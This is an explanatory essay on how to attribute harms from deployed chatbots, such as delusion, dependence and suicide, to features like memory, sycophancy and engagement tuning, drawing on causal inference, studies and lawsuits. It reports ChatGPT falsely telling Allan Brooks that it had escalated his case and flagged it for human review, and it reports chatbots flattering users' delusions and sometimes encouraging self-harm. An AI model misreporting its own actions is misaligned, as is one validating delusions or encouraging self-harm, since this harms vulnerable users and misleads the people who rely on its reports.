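# Attributing User Harm to Specific Product Features of Deployed Chatbots

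## What it means to say that a feature caused harm

Some people talk for weeks or months with general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or with companion apps such as Replika, which offer a lasting friend or partner. Many go to them for advice, comfort or company. Some users have come to harm during this time, becoming dependent on the chatbot, losing touch with reality or killing themselves. Attribution is the attempt to find out what caused the harm, whether in the product or outside it. Researchers do this to learn how the products affect people, companies to decide what to change, and courts to decide who is liable.

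Suppose a woman has a breakdown after months with a chatbot that remembers what she tells it, praises her ideas and keeps the same warm character from day to day. To know whether one of these features caused the breakdown, we would need to know whether she would have been spared if the company had sold the same product without the memory, without the praise or with a blander character. The praise may have done the damage by itself, or only because memory carried each day's false belief into the next day's conversation. The number of hours she spent may have mattered more than anything the chatbot wrote, or she may have been falling ill already. Plaintiffs now bring this question to court, usually in a looser form. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a mother has sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, though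 "design" can mean many things.

### The parts of the product

A feature is a part of a chatbot product that its maker could change or switch off while leaving the rest in place. A user's loneliness is therefore not a feature, however much it affects the outcome.

Memory is the product's use of information from a user's earlier conversations in later ones. Separate software stores facts or summaries from those conversations and adds them to the model's input, usually without changing the underlying model. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes what such software preserves as a model of the user, which helps personalise the product and brings people back. Persona persistence, where the chatbot keeps the same apparent character across sessions and updates, does not require memory of the user, because a fixed set of instructions can produce it.

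Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as claiming feelings, disclosing personal details and showing signs of attachment. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, breaks this and related behaviour into eight types, each defined narrowly enough to check against a single reply. They include claiming emotions, asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's sake, presenting the chatbot as better than human company, and promising to back the user's beliefs whatever the evidence. The last is an extreme case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Voice lets the chatbot speak aloud, which adds tone and pace to the words. Some products also prolong sessions with prompts, such as a question at the end of every reply or an appeal when the user says goodbye.

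Engagement tuning fits awkwardly on the list of features. It means training or selecting a model so that people rate it higher, talk to it longer or come back more often. It meets the definition of a feature because a company could train its model differently, but users experience only its effects, which may include more flattery or more closing questions. Engagement tuning and sycophancy may therefore not be competing explanations for a harm, since the tuning may have caused the harm by making the model more sycophantic.

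### Four questions under one name

"Do chatbots harm people?" can stand for any of these:

1. What does using a chatbot do, compared with not using one?
2. What does using it more do, compared with using it less?
3. What difference does one feature make on average, among people who all use the chatbot?
4. What difference did one feature make to one particular person?

Evidence on one of these is often mistaken for evidence on another. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier sessions, a summary of an intake questionnaire, or no prior information. Several changes over the five days, including in how close people felt to the chatbot, came mainly from repeated exposure rather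 than personalisation, though personalisation did alter how people sought advice and shared information. Someone who studied only the group with session summaries would have attributed changes to the chatbot's memory that also occurred without it. Every group used a chatbot, so some of the changes attributed to repeated exposure might have come from thinking about relationships for five days.

Each of the four questions compares what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the feature or without the chatbot. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, introduces the idea with Zeus, a patient who dies five days after a heart transplant. Y(1) is his outcome with the transplant and Y(0) is his outcome without it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. If Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, the transplant killed him. But nobody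 can observe Y(0), because Zeus had the transplant. Similarly, the woman with the breakdown had memory switched on, so nobody can observe how she would have fared over those months with it off. A court can therefore at best weigh the probability that a feature caused one person's harm.

A feature's average effect on a group is easier to estimate than its effect on one person. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) across the group minus the mean of Y(0). Random assignment gives an estimate of it because only chance and the feature separate the people who have the feature from those who do not. However, an average can hide differences between people. A feature that comforts many users and badly harms a few may show an average effect near zero, or even a benefit. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), which reports two experiments with 3,500 people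 in ten countries, found that the feared consequences of humanlike design were not universal.

Without random assignment, an association between a feature and harm has two further possible explanations. One is confounding, a misleading association that arises when a third factor affects both exposure and outcome. For example, lonely people may be more likely both to leave memory on and to become depressed, which would make memory look harmful even if it had no effect. The other is reverse causation, in which distress leads people to use the chatbot, such as by talking to it late at night. A survey taken at a single point in time would find heavy users more distressed whether the use caused the distress or the distress caused the use.

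Researchers can measure loneliness, age, diagnosis and much else, and compare people who are alike in these respects. But as Hernán and Robins stress, they cannot test whether an important variable is still missing, however many they measure. Finding a third factor also doesn't rule out the product as a cause. In a suit that Law360 reported in *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness might account for both the conversations and the crisis, or it might equally have made the chatbot's replies dangerous to him, in which case the illness and the replies were both causes.

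### Without memory, but with what instead?

An effect is a difference between two situations, so a claim about the effect of memory is incomplete until someone specifies what would replace memory. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made the general point in a 2016 article called "Does water kill?", and Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, rebuilds the example phrase by phrase. John Snow deduced that water was killing people in the London cholera epidemic of 1854, but the claim that drinking water kills is too vague, even if it is narrowed to a swig of fresh water. Specifying a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September helps, but the claim still needs a comparison, such as "compared with drinking all your water from other pumps". The choice of comparison matters because drinking from the pump would have looked beneficial compared with drinking nothing for those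 eleven days. Hernán advises adding detail until "no meaningful vagueness remains".

"Without memory" is imprecise in the same way. It could mean that the product stores no facts about the user but lets a single conversation run for months, that the user starts a fresh chat each day, or that the chatbot sees a profile the user writes and edits, with details such as her job and diagnosis, but nothing from her earlier conversations. Suppose the danger lies in the chatbot returning to a delusion it helped to build. A months-long conversation would preserve that danger, because the old messages can stay in the text the model reads, while a fresh chat each day would largely remove it. Memory could then be harmful compared with the fresh chat but make no difference compared with the months-long conversation. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues allows two such comparisons, of conversation summaries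 with a blank slate and with a fixed profile, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

The question about using a chatbot *more* is even vaguer. Hernán and Robins imagine Zeus gaining 20 kilograms by the age of 40 in two parallel universes. In one he exercises less and later dies of a heart attack; in the other he eats more and has not had one by 50. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" has no single value, because it depends on how he gains them. Hours with a chatbot can likewise rise because the app sends notifications, because voice lets someone talk while cooking, or because a marriage ends, and an extra hour probably doesn't have the same effect in all three cases.

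Some methodologists think this demand goes too far. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that it would stop epidemiologists from calling states such as obesity or high blood pressure causes. Judea Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, treats interventions as just a convenient way to investigate causal relations, which hold whether or not anyone intervenes. Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, reply to Vandenbroucke and colleagues that the intervention should ideally be sufficiently specific, but need not be feasible today. The dispute matters little for chatbot features, since a maker can by definition change them. It matters more for loneliness, dependence and heavy use, which are states that can arise in many ways.

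Hernán and Robins leave it to experts to judge how specific a description must be, and note that no one records which direction a runner goes around the park. Whether the software stores its summary as a list or a paragraph is probably just as unimportant, but whether the user can see and delete the summary may well matter.

### When features come together

Makers do not always build features so that each can be turned off separately. *ZifaMem* (2026) presents one structured memory for persona, preference and emotional continuity in AI companions, and turning off such a system would presumably remove some of the companion's character along with its memories. An update can also change several features at once, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did. Comparing outcomes before and after such an update measures the combined effect of the changes. More data from the same update will not separate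 the effects of two features, because researchers need some users who have one without the other, and this kind of update supplies none.

Separating them still does not guarantee that blame can be divided cleanly. The invented rates below describe four versions of a chatbot, each with 10,000 users who are alike in every other respect.

| Version (invented figures) | Share of users who come to harm | Number per 10,000 |
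|---|---|---|
| Neither memory nor sycophancy | 1.0% | 100 |
| Memory alone | 1.0% | 100 |
| Sycophancy alone | 1.5% | 150 |
| Both | 3.0% | 300 |

Suppose the company sells the version with both memory and sycophancy, and its users are harmed at a rate 2.0 percentage points higher than users of the version with neither. Removing only memory lowers the rate to 1.5%, which prevents 1.5 points, or 75% of the excess. Removing only sycophancy lowers it to 1.0%, which prevents all 2.0 points, or 100%. The shares of the excess attributed to the two features therefore add up to 175%.

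The arithmetic is sound. If neither feature ever protects anyone, 150 of the 300 people came to harm only because both features were present. Removing either one would have spared them, so all 150 count towards each feature's share. Epidemiologists call this interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the presence of another. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives a similar example with smoking and asbestos. Among 1,000 people exposed to both, 35 develop lung cancer. Without smoking, 30 of those cases would not have occurred, and without asbestos, 25 would not have, so smoking's share is 86% and asbestos's is 71%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) notes that the official shares of oesophageal cancer deaths due to five risk factors add up to 115.8%, which leaves no room for any other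 cause.

Lee and Wu address this problem by giving the interaction its own share. For the invented chatbot, their method assigns a third of the harm to background causes, a sixth to sycophancy alone, half to the combination of sycophancy and memory, and none to memory alone. These shares add up to 100%, but they don't divide the combination's half between the two features, and a court would need that division to apportion damages.

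Because the two features interact, an experiment's result also depends on which versions of the chatbot it compares. If researchers add memory to a chatbot that does not flatter, they will measure an effect of zero, which is correct for that chatbot but badly misleading about the product on sale. If they test sycophancy in a single session, where memory has no earlier conversations to draw on, they will find an effect of half a point, a quarter of what removing sycophancy from the full product would prevent. If they run all four versions with equal groups and average over the other feature, as is common, they will attribute 0.75 points to memory and 1.25 to sycophancy. Neither figure is the harm the company would prevent by removing that feature from the version it sells, even though the two add up to 2.0 and look like shares of blame.

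Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, state that, in general, how strong a cause appears depends on how common its partner causes are. A partner cause can be another feature, but it can also be an illness, a bereavement or a habit of not sleeping. A chatbot's memory feature could therefore look harmless in a trial of healthy volunteers and still do serious damage among people prone to delusions.

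### Holding time constant

It is usually a mistake to estimate the harm caused by a chatbot's memory feature by comparing only people who spend the same amount of time with the chatbot. Users with memory may spend longer with it, and if memory harms them partly by keeping them talking, this comparison leaves out that part of the harm. Researchers would then report only the harm memory does in other ways and might call it the whole effect.

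The error can make a feature look more harmful than it is, as well as safer. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulation of education and breast cancer. In the simulation, women with more education had a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher. Education also made women less likely to smoke, and smoking raised the risk. When Smit and colleagues adjusted for smoking, they removed this protective route, and the apparent effect of education rose from 2 points to 13. Depending on the relative strength of the routes, the same adjustment can even reverse the direction of an effect. Memory might work like education here if it shortened sessions by sparing people from explaining themselves again each evening. Adjusting for time would then exaggerate memory's harm.

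Even when users are randomly assigned to a feature, the analysis can bias the result. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that social scientists often distort their own experiments by controlling for something the treatment could have changed, or by dropping participants on that basis. For example, a trial of chatbot memory might analyze only people who chatted for more than an hour a day. If all sorts of people chat that long with memory on, but mostly very lonely people do with it off, the analysis compares a mixed group with a lonelier one, and memory may appear protective.

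Adjusting for time spent can make sense when the question is how memory affects harm apart from the time it adds. Answering this narrower question requires further assumptions, notably that nothing unmeasured affects both time spent and harm.

### What counts as harm

Studies of chatbots measure many different outcomes as "harm", which this section has so far treated as a single yes or no. The mildest measures are people's ratings, after a session, of their mood or how close they feel to the chatbot. Questionnaires on loneliness and emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it) measure something more lasting. Other measures track behaviour, such as whether people turn less to friends for advice. The most severe outcomes are psychotic episodes, suicide attempts and deaths. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three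 lawsuits against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old and mental health harms to other users.

A feature can change one of these measures without changing another. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on people's social and emotional health but made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. Whether that counts as harm depends on how the friendship later affects them, and few trials last long enough to observe this.

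Experiments mostly measure mild harms because detecting rare, severe ones takes far more participants. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, enough to detect a shift of about a third of a standard deviation on a questionnaire. A trial would need roughly 1,500 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between the invented rates of 1.5% and 3.0%. If the harm were a hundred times rarer, as a psychiatric emergency might be, it would need nearly 160,000. Only a company with a very large user base could run such a trial. The lawsuits concern severe events that existing trials are too small to detect. Applying the tr
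ial results to those events requires assuming that a feature which slightly raises dependence scores among volunteers also raises the number of crises among millions of users. That may be true, but a shift in the average score does not establish it, because the crises may come from a few people whose reactions hardly affect the average.

Akpinar and colleagues argue that companies cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because it may build up over many conversations and depends on circumstances in the user's life that the logs do not contain. Their software instead looks for the eight risky behaviours in the chatbot's replies and counts how often they recur. It was least accurate at detecting when the chatbot claimed to have emotions, a central part of relationship-seeking. Because the counts measure only the chatbot's behaviour, a company whose update halved them would still have to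 find out whether users were better off.

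## Case reports, transcripts and lawsuits

A case report describes what happened to one person. It can establish that a harm occurred, the order of events and, if the conversations survive, what the chatbot wrote. It cannot show what would have happened without a particular feature, so it seldom identifies the feature responsible, though it can rule some out, such as those introduced after the harm.

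### A million words with ChatGPT

For nearly a month around May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. It told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die, and that he should alert the US National Security Agency. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, which run to over a million words. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, did the analysis with Brooks's permission.

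Flattery in a transcript suggests sycophancy, but a chatbot may also endorse a false discovery because it can't spot the error or because it is continuing what looks like a science-fiction story. Someone could test this by giving the same model the same discovery twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model praised the first and rejected the second, sycophancy would be the better explanation. The transcript alone doesn't allow this comparison because it contains only one of the two answers.

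The delusion also lasted for weeks, so memory might have contributed. The transcript alone can't establish this, because a chatbot may return to last week's theme through memory, because the conversation never ended, or because the user has just typed it again. An investigator would need a record of all the text the software fed to the model before each reply to tell these apart. The transcript also runs to a million words, so the amount of use is another possible cause.

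When Brooks eventually realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review. Both claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability. ChatGPT had misdescribed its own abilities, a fault Adler would reduce by giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of them. These falsehoods came too late to have started Brooks's delusion, but they may well have added to his distress.

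Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. Their reply was a stock answer about personalisation, so it isn't evidence that memory was to blame. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests OpenAI could have detected the problem, which is relevant to negligence but doesn't show which feature started it.

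OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in late April 2025, before Brooks's episode in May, so that update alone can't explain the episode. The versions before and after it may also have flattered users.

### Logs and reports from people who came forward

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. They recruited through a survey, word of mouth, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, which is why all 19 users had delusions.

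The team read the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a single message. A Gemini model then applied the codes. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of 560 sampled messages. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters.

Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages by one of the paper's figures and more than 80% by another. But one of the sycophancy codes covers restating what the user has just said, which chatbots also do in ordinary conversations, and it applied to 36.3% of their messages. The finding that 37.5% of messages attributed grand significance to users or their ideas is more informative, but the study has no logs from similar people who came to no harm to compare it with.

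After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such talk could promote heavy use or result from it. They also found that once a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do so within the next three messages. If chatbots mostly declare love after the user has, the behaviour looks more like sycophancy than relationship-seeking, though an earlier, subtler invitation from the chatbot could have produced the same pattern.

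Some users worked hard to preserve "their" chatbot's personality between sessions. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would do this, then pasted it into many later conversations. Switching off the memory feature might have done little for this user, because the pasted message served as a substitute. A trial that randomly removes memory from ordinary volunteers would probably include few people this determined.

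The logs show most clearly that safeguards can fail. After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. Establishing that this happens doesn't require a control group. Moore was more careful about causation, saying in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

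*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger collection with less detail about each person. It covered 185 accounts that people had submitted to the Human Line Project's website, 95 about themselves and 90 about a relative, partner or friend. Pairs of clinically experienced raters coded the accounts, and a third rater settled disagreements. The raters judged delusions present in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide. Both studies drew on the same support group, so some people may appear in both, and the two should not count as independent confirmation.

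The form's questions affected what the accounts contain. The version for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had called the AI conscious, alive or real, which may partly explain why belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme. It also had a question about which platform the person used, but none about which model, or whether memory or voice was on. It had no question about psychiatric diagnoses, which appear in 8.9% of second-hand accounts and 54.7% of first-hand ones.

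Onset fell between April and September 2025 in most of the 86 accounts that gave a month. Morrin and colleagues note that the sycophantic update and cross-chat memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, both arrived in April, while chatbot use was also growing. Any of these could have produced the cluster, as could the publicity that led people to recognise and report their own experience. The researchers describe their findings as a preliminary signal, not evidence of causation.

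Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, covers a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment and suicidal acts. Dupré's headline cites "new research" and says that chatbots appear to be causing serious harm, but the paper draws on existing research, so its link can be no stronger than the studies behind it. A co-author told Northeastern University that the paper was a call to action. *Tool or Companion?* covers similar topics and usefully separates mechanisms that have direct evidence from those it only proposes.

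Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed press coverage of 36 mental health crises. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which summarises their findings, some crises came within 48 hours of exposure and others after months. If the press reports are accurate, severe harm doesn't require long exposure, though long exposure may still raise the risk.

### What the complaints call defects

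Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, survived an overdose in late March 2025 and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) names memory, humanlike design and sycophancy as features that put engagement ahead of safety. It alleges that GPT-4o affirmed his belief that he was Jesus, told him he was not deluded, and eventually wrote to him as God. The complaint quotes the chat logs at length, and a court can check those quotations against the originals far more easily than it can establish how the messages affected him.

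According to the complaint, OpenAI turned memory on by default, and ChatGPT stored details of Lines's diagnosis, medication and beliefs and used them to keep him engaged. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to act on what it knew about his illness. These criticisms call for different remedies, because removing memory would have given ChatGPT less to build intimacy with but would also have removed the stored diagnosis that could have prompted caution.

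"Memory" is ambiguous here too. The overdose came before cross-chat memory arrived in April 2025, so the relevant feature up to then was presumably the older one, which saved selected details, or just the earlier messages in a long conversation. In *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, Brinsa criticises the complaint for blurring such distinctions and points out that the worst exchanges took place in March, before the April update.

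The complaint describes other possible causes. Lines suffered a traumatic brain injury in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. On 10 February 2025 he had a manic episode on a plane, which had to divert. The earliest quoted reply that affirms his religious beliefs dates from 1 March, although the complaint says that his conversations had become more spiritual, and the chatbot's answers less objective, before the flight. It is therefore hard to blame the March replies for starting the mania, but they could have prolonged or deepened it. The complaint calls GPT-4o an "accelerant", which fits that weaker claim.

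OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, said it was reviewing the filing and pointed to its work training ChatGPT to recognise distress. According to Brinsa, the company had not answered the specific allegations by mid-September 2026.

California law doesn't require Lines to isolate each feature's effect as a scientist would. A product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The complaint alleges both, and also pleads the "cumulative effect" of the features. A California statute bars OpenAI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but does not stop it from arguing that the illness caused it.

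In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claim wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegations that ChatGPT became his confidant and therapist, and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations, as it does with requests for copyrighted material. Much of this concerns a missing safeguard, so the relevant counterfactual is the same product with that safeguard added. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death, blamed misuse of the product, and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about the transcript, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still do harm in its other replies.

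In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become intensely attached to a character on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. This gives plaintiffs a strong reason to base their claims on the app's features rather than on what the chatbot said. The ruling did not establish that any feature caused Setzer's death, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the allegations as true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence.

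Juries may accept several features together as the cause of harm. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* notes that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design features that led to a user's distress.

### What coincidence alone would produce

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that about 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. That is between 14 and 15 per 100,000. If a chatbot has 100 million users whose suicide rate is 14 per 100,000 a year, 14,000 of them will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect on any of them. If a tenth of users open the app on any given day, about 1,400 of those 14,000 will have used it on the day they died.

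If a chatbot raised or lowered this rate by 5%, there would be 700 more or 700 fewer deaths a year. Either way, there would be thousands of bereaved families, some with distressing transcripts, and journalists and lawyers could find dozens of cases. The number of known cases therefore doesn't show whether the rate has risen. Chung and colleagues found that press coverage concentrates on severe outcomes, especially suicides among young people, which makes it a particularly poor guide.

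Large totals taken from usage data have the same weakness. The Lines complaint cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and equates this to about 800,000 of OpenAI's 800 million users, though 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000. Either figure counts people who may be ill, regardless of the cause.

Even if coincidence explains why a person who died had been using a chatbot, it doesn't explain what the chatbot wrote. A chatbot that encourages someone to die has failed, whether or not the person would otherwise have lived.

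Looking only at harmed users also makes it impossible to tell whether a feature is linked to harm or just common. Suppose 95 of 100 harmed users had memory switched on. If 95% of all users have it on, that is the expected number. If only 60% do, the odds that a harmed user had memory on are nearly 13 times the odds among users generally, and memory deserves investigation. If 99% do, harmed users are less likely than others to have it on, and memory looks protective. Choosing between these readings requires data on other users, and even then confounding could mislead.

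### From a raised rate to one person

Suppose that better studies did show that a feature raises the rate of some harm. A court would still have to decide whether it harmed this plaintiff. The usual starting point is the relative risk, or RR, which is the rate with the feature divided by the rate without it. If 100 in 10,000 people come to harm without the feature and 130 with it, the RR is 1.3. Thirty of the 130 cases are extra. For a case picked at random from the 130, the probability that the feature caused it is 30/130, or 23%. In general:

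probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

The probability exceeds 50% only when the RR exceeds 2. In the invented example of the four chatbots, removing sycophancy from the full product would cut the rate from 3.0% to 1.0%, for an RR of 3 and a probability of 67%. Removing memory would cut it from 3.0% to 1.5%, for an RR of 2 and a probability of 50%. A plaintiff who must show that a feature more likely than not caused the harm would therefore win a claim about sycophancy and narrowly lose one about memory, even though half of the cases required both features.

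The formula assumes that the RR is free of confounding and applies to people like the plaintiff. It also assumes that the feature never protects anyone and never merely hastens a harm that would have come later. When either of the last two assumptions fails, the formula understates causation. If the feature spares 20 of the original 100 people and harms 50 others, the total is still 130 and the RR is still 1.3, but the feature caused 50 of the 130 cases, or 38%. Or the feature might bring forward by two years every breakdown that would have happened within a five-year study. If the study counts only how many people broke down, the RR will be 1 and the formula will give a probability of zero, although the feature affected every one of them.

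The RR is also an average. If a tenth of the cases that occur without the feature are in people with bipolar disorder, and the feature quadruples their rate but affects nobody else, the overall RR is again 1.3. The probability is then 75% for a plaintiff with bipolar disorder and zero for anyone else, so the general figure of 23% is wrong for both.

Courts have not settled on one approach to proving causation. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US federal appeals court required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk. Other courts let experts combine a smaller relative risk with evidence about the individual, such as the absence of other likely causes. California juries generally ask whether a defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm, though it need not be the only one. For now the dispute is somewhat theoretical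 for chatbots, because existing research trials are too small to supply a relative risk for suicide or psychosis, so lawyers have to rely on the transcript and the timeline.

### Stopping and starting again

Anecdotes still deserve attention. Drug regulators often act on case reports, because people could die while they wait for a trial large enough to detect a rare harm. Doctors' reports exposed the danger of thalidomide in 1961, partly because the limb defects were distinctive and otherwise very rare. Delusions and suicide are neither distinctive nor very rare, although a delusion about a chatbot has distinctive content. Even that content may not show that the chatbot caused the delusion, because people who are falling ill may build their delusions out of whatever technology is around. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled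 them.

Drug safety monitors also ask whether a reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug, and whether it returns when the patient takes it again. Naranjo and colleagues published a widely used scale in 1981 that gives one point for the first and two for the second, because a reaction is unlikely to return with the drug by coincidence. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to switch off one feature, change nothing else, see whether the person improves, and then switch it back on to see whether the harm returns. If the person stopped using the chatbot altogether, any improvement could be linked to the product but not to a particular feature.

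The Lines case contains rough versions of both steps, but neither provides strong evidence. Lines kept using GPT-4o almost daily through April and May 2025, until he came out of the episode with medical help. His recovery despite continued use is mild evidence that the chatbot was not sustaining the illness by then, though treatment might have overcome its influence. In October 2025 he asked the chatbot to let him speak with God, and this time it refused to impersonate a divine being. The complaint argues that OpenAI had "the tools to prevent Michael's delusions all along". The refusal shows that OpenAI could change the behaviour, but not that the change would have prevented his delusions in March, since both his condition and the product had changed in the meantime.

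Withdrawal can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that people may grieve when they lose a chatbot they rely on, and that in rare cases of delusional attachment the loss may be more dangerous. A user might therefore get worse after losing a harmful feature. Conversely, manic episodes usually end eventually, so someone who stops using the chatbot at the worst point will often improve whatever the cause. A delusion may also continue after the feature that started it is gone. Deliberately restoring a suspect feature to someone who has just recovered from psychosis would be indefensible.

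The test is better suited to milder, reversible outcomes, such as lost sleep or emotional dependence. A volunteer could use a chatbot with memory on for some two-week periods and off for others, in random order, and record their sleep. If their sleep worsened each time memory was turned back on, that would be good evidence of the feature's effect on that person, which is otherwise very hard to get. Companies sometimes withdraw and restore a feature for everyone, as Replika did, but then the change affects all users at once and nobody controls the timing.

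A useful report of harm would record the model version, whether memory was on, what the chatbot had stored, and when the symptoms began relative to each. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with researchers, including borderline cases in which worrying use led to no reported harm. These borderline cases could begin to supply the comparison group that data from support groups and lawsuits lacks.

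## Surveys and usage records

Surveys and usage records supply a comparison group, because they cover users who came to no harm as well as those who did. They also show people using chatbots as they normally would. But users choose their own product, settings and hours of use, often for reasons connected to how they feel.

### Companionship on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The researchers calculated a well-being score by averaging each participant's answers to six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and social support. A subgroup of 237 also donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* has since published the study, according to *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*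 (Stanford HAI, 2026).

After adjustment for age, gender, relationship status, time since joining and intensity of use, the 11.8% who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than the rest (apparently in points on a seven-point scale). Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from people's descriptions of their chatbots or from the donated chats.

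More intensive use, by contrast, was associated with higher well-being. But the intensity scale measures not only time spent but also how proud people are of using chatbots and how sorry they would be to lose them, so a happy person who likes chatbots could score higher than an unhappy person who uses them for longer. Among the people who donated chats, intensity had no clear link with well-being.

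Zhang and colleagues report that the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was wider among intensive users. The gap was wider because, among people with other purposes, well-being was 0.30 higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Among companionship users the figure was 0.30 − 0.31, or roughly zero, so the estimates don't show that intensive companionship users were worse off than light ones.

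Stanford HAI also says that intense use among people with small social networks was correlated with poor well-being. But in the paper's regression, the positive link between intensity of use and well-being was strongest among these people, although their well-being was lower overall.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't establish whether using chatbots for companionship lowers well-being or unhappy people seek companionship from chatbots. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, as we would expect if isolation came first.

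The study also provides little evidence about features. Companionship is a purpose users bring to the app, and people with other purposes used the same app. The purposes also overlap, since 46.8% of those who chose a main purpose other than companionship still described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers are now investigating which features of the interaction might explain the correlation.

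### The same people a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Its recruitment rules and sample make-up closely match the earlier survey's, so the two studies probably share many participants and are not independent.

Measuring people's well-being twice helps because someone who is unhappy in the first survey will probably be unhappy in the second, whatever the chatbot does. The analysis therefore predicts later well-being from earlier well-being, earlier use and later use. In effect, it compares people who started out equally happy and checks whether the heavier users ended up less happy. This largely rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that heavy users were already unhappier at the start and stayed that way.

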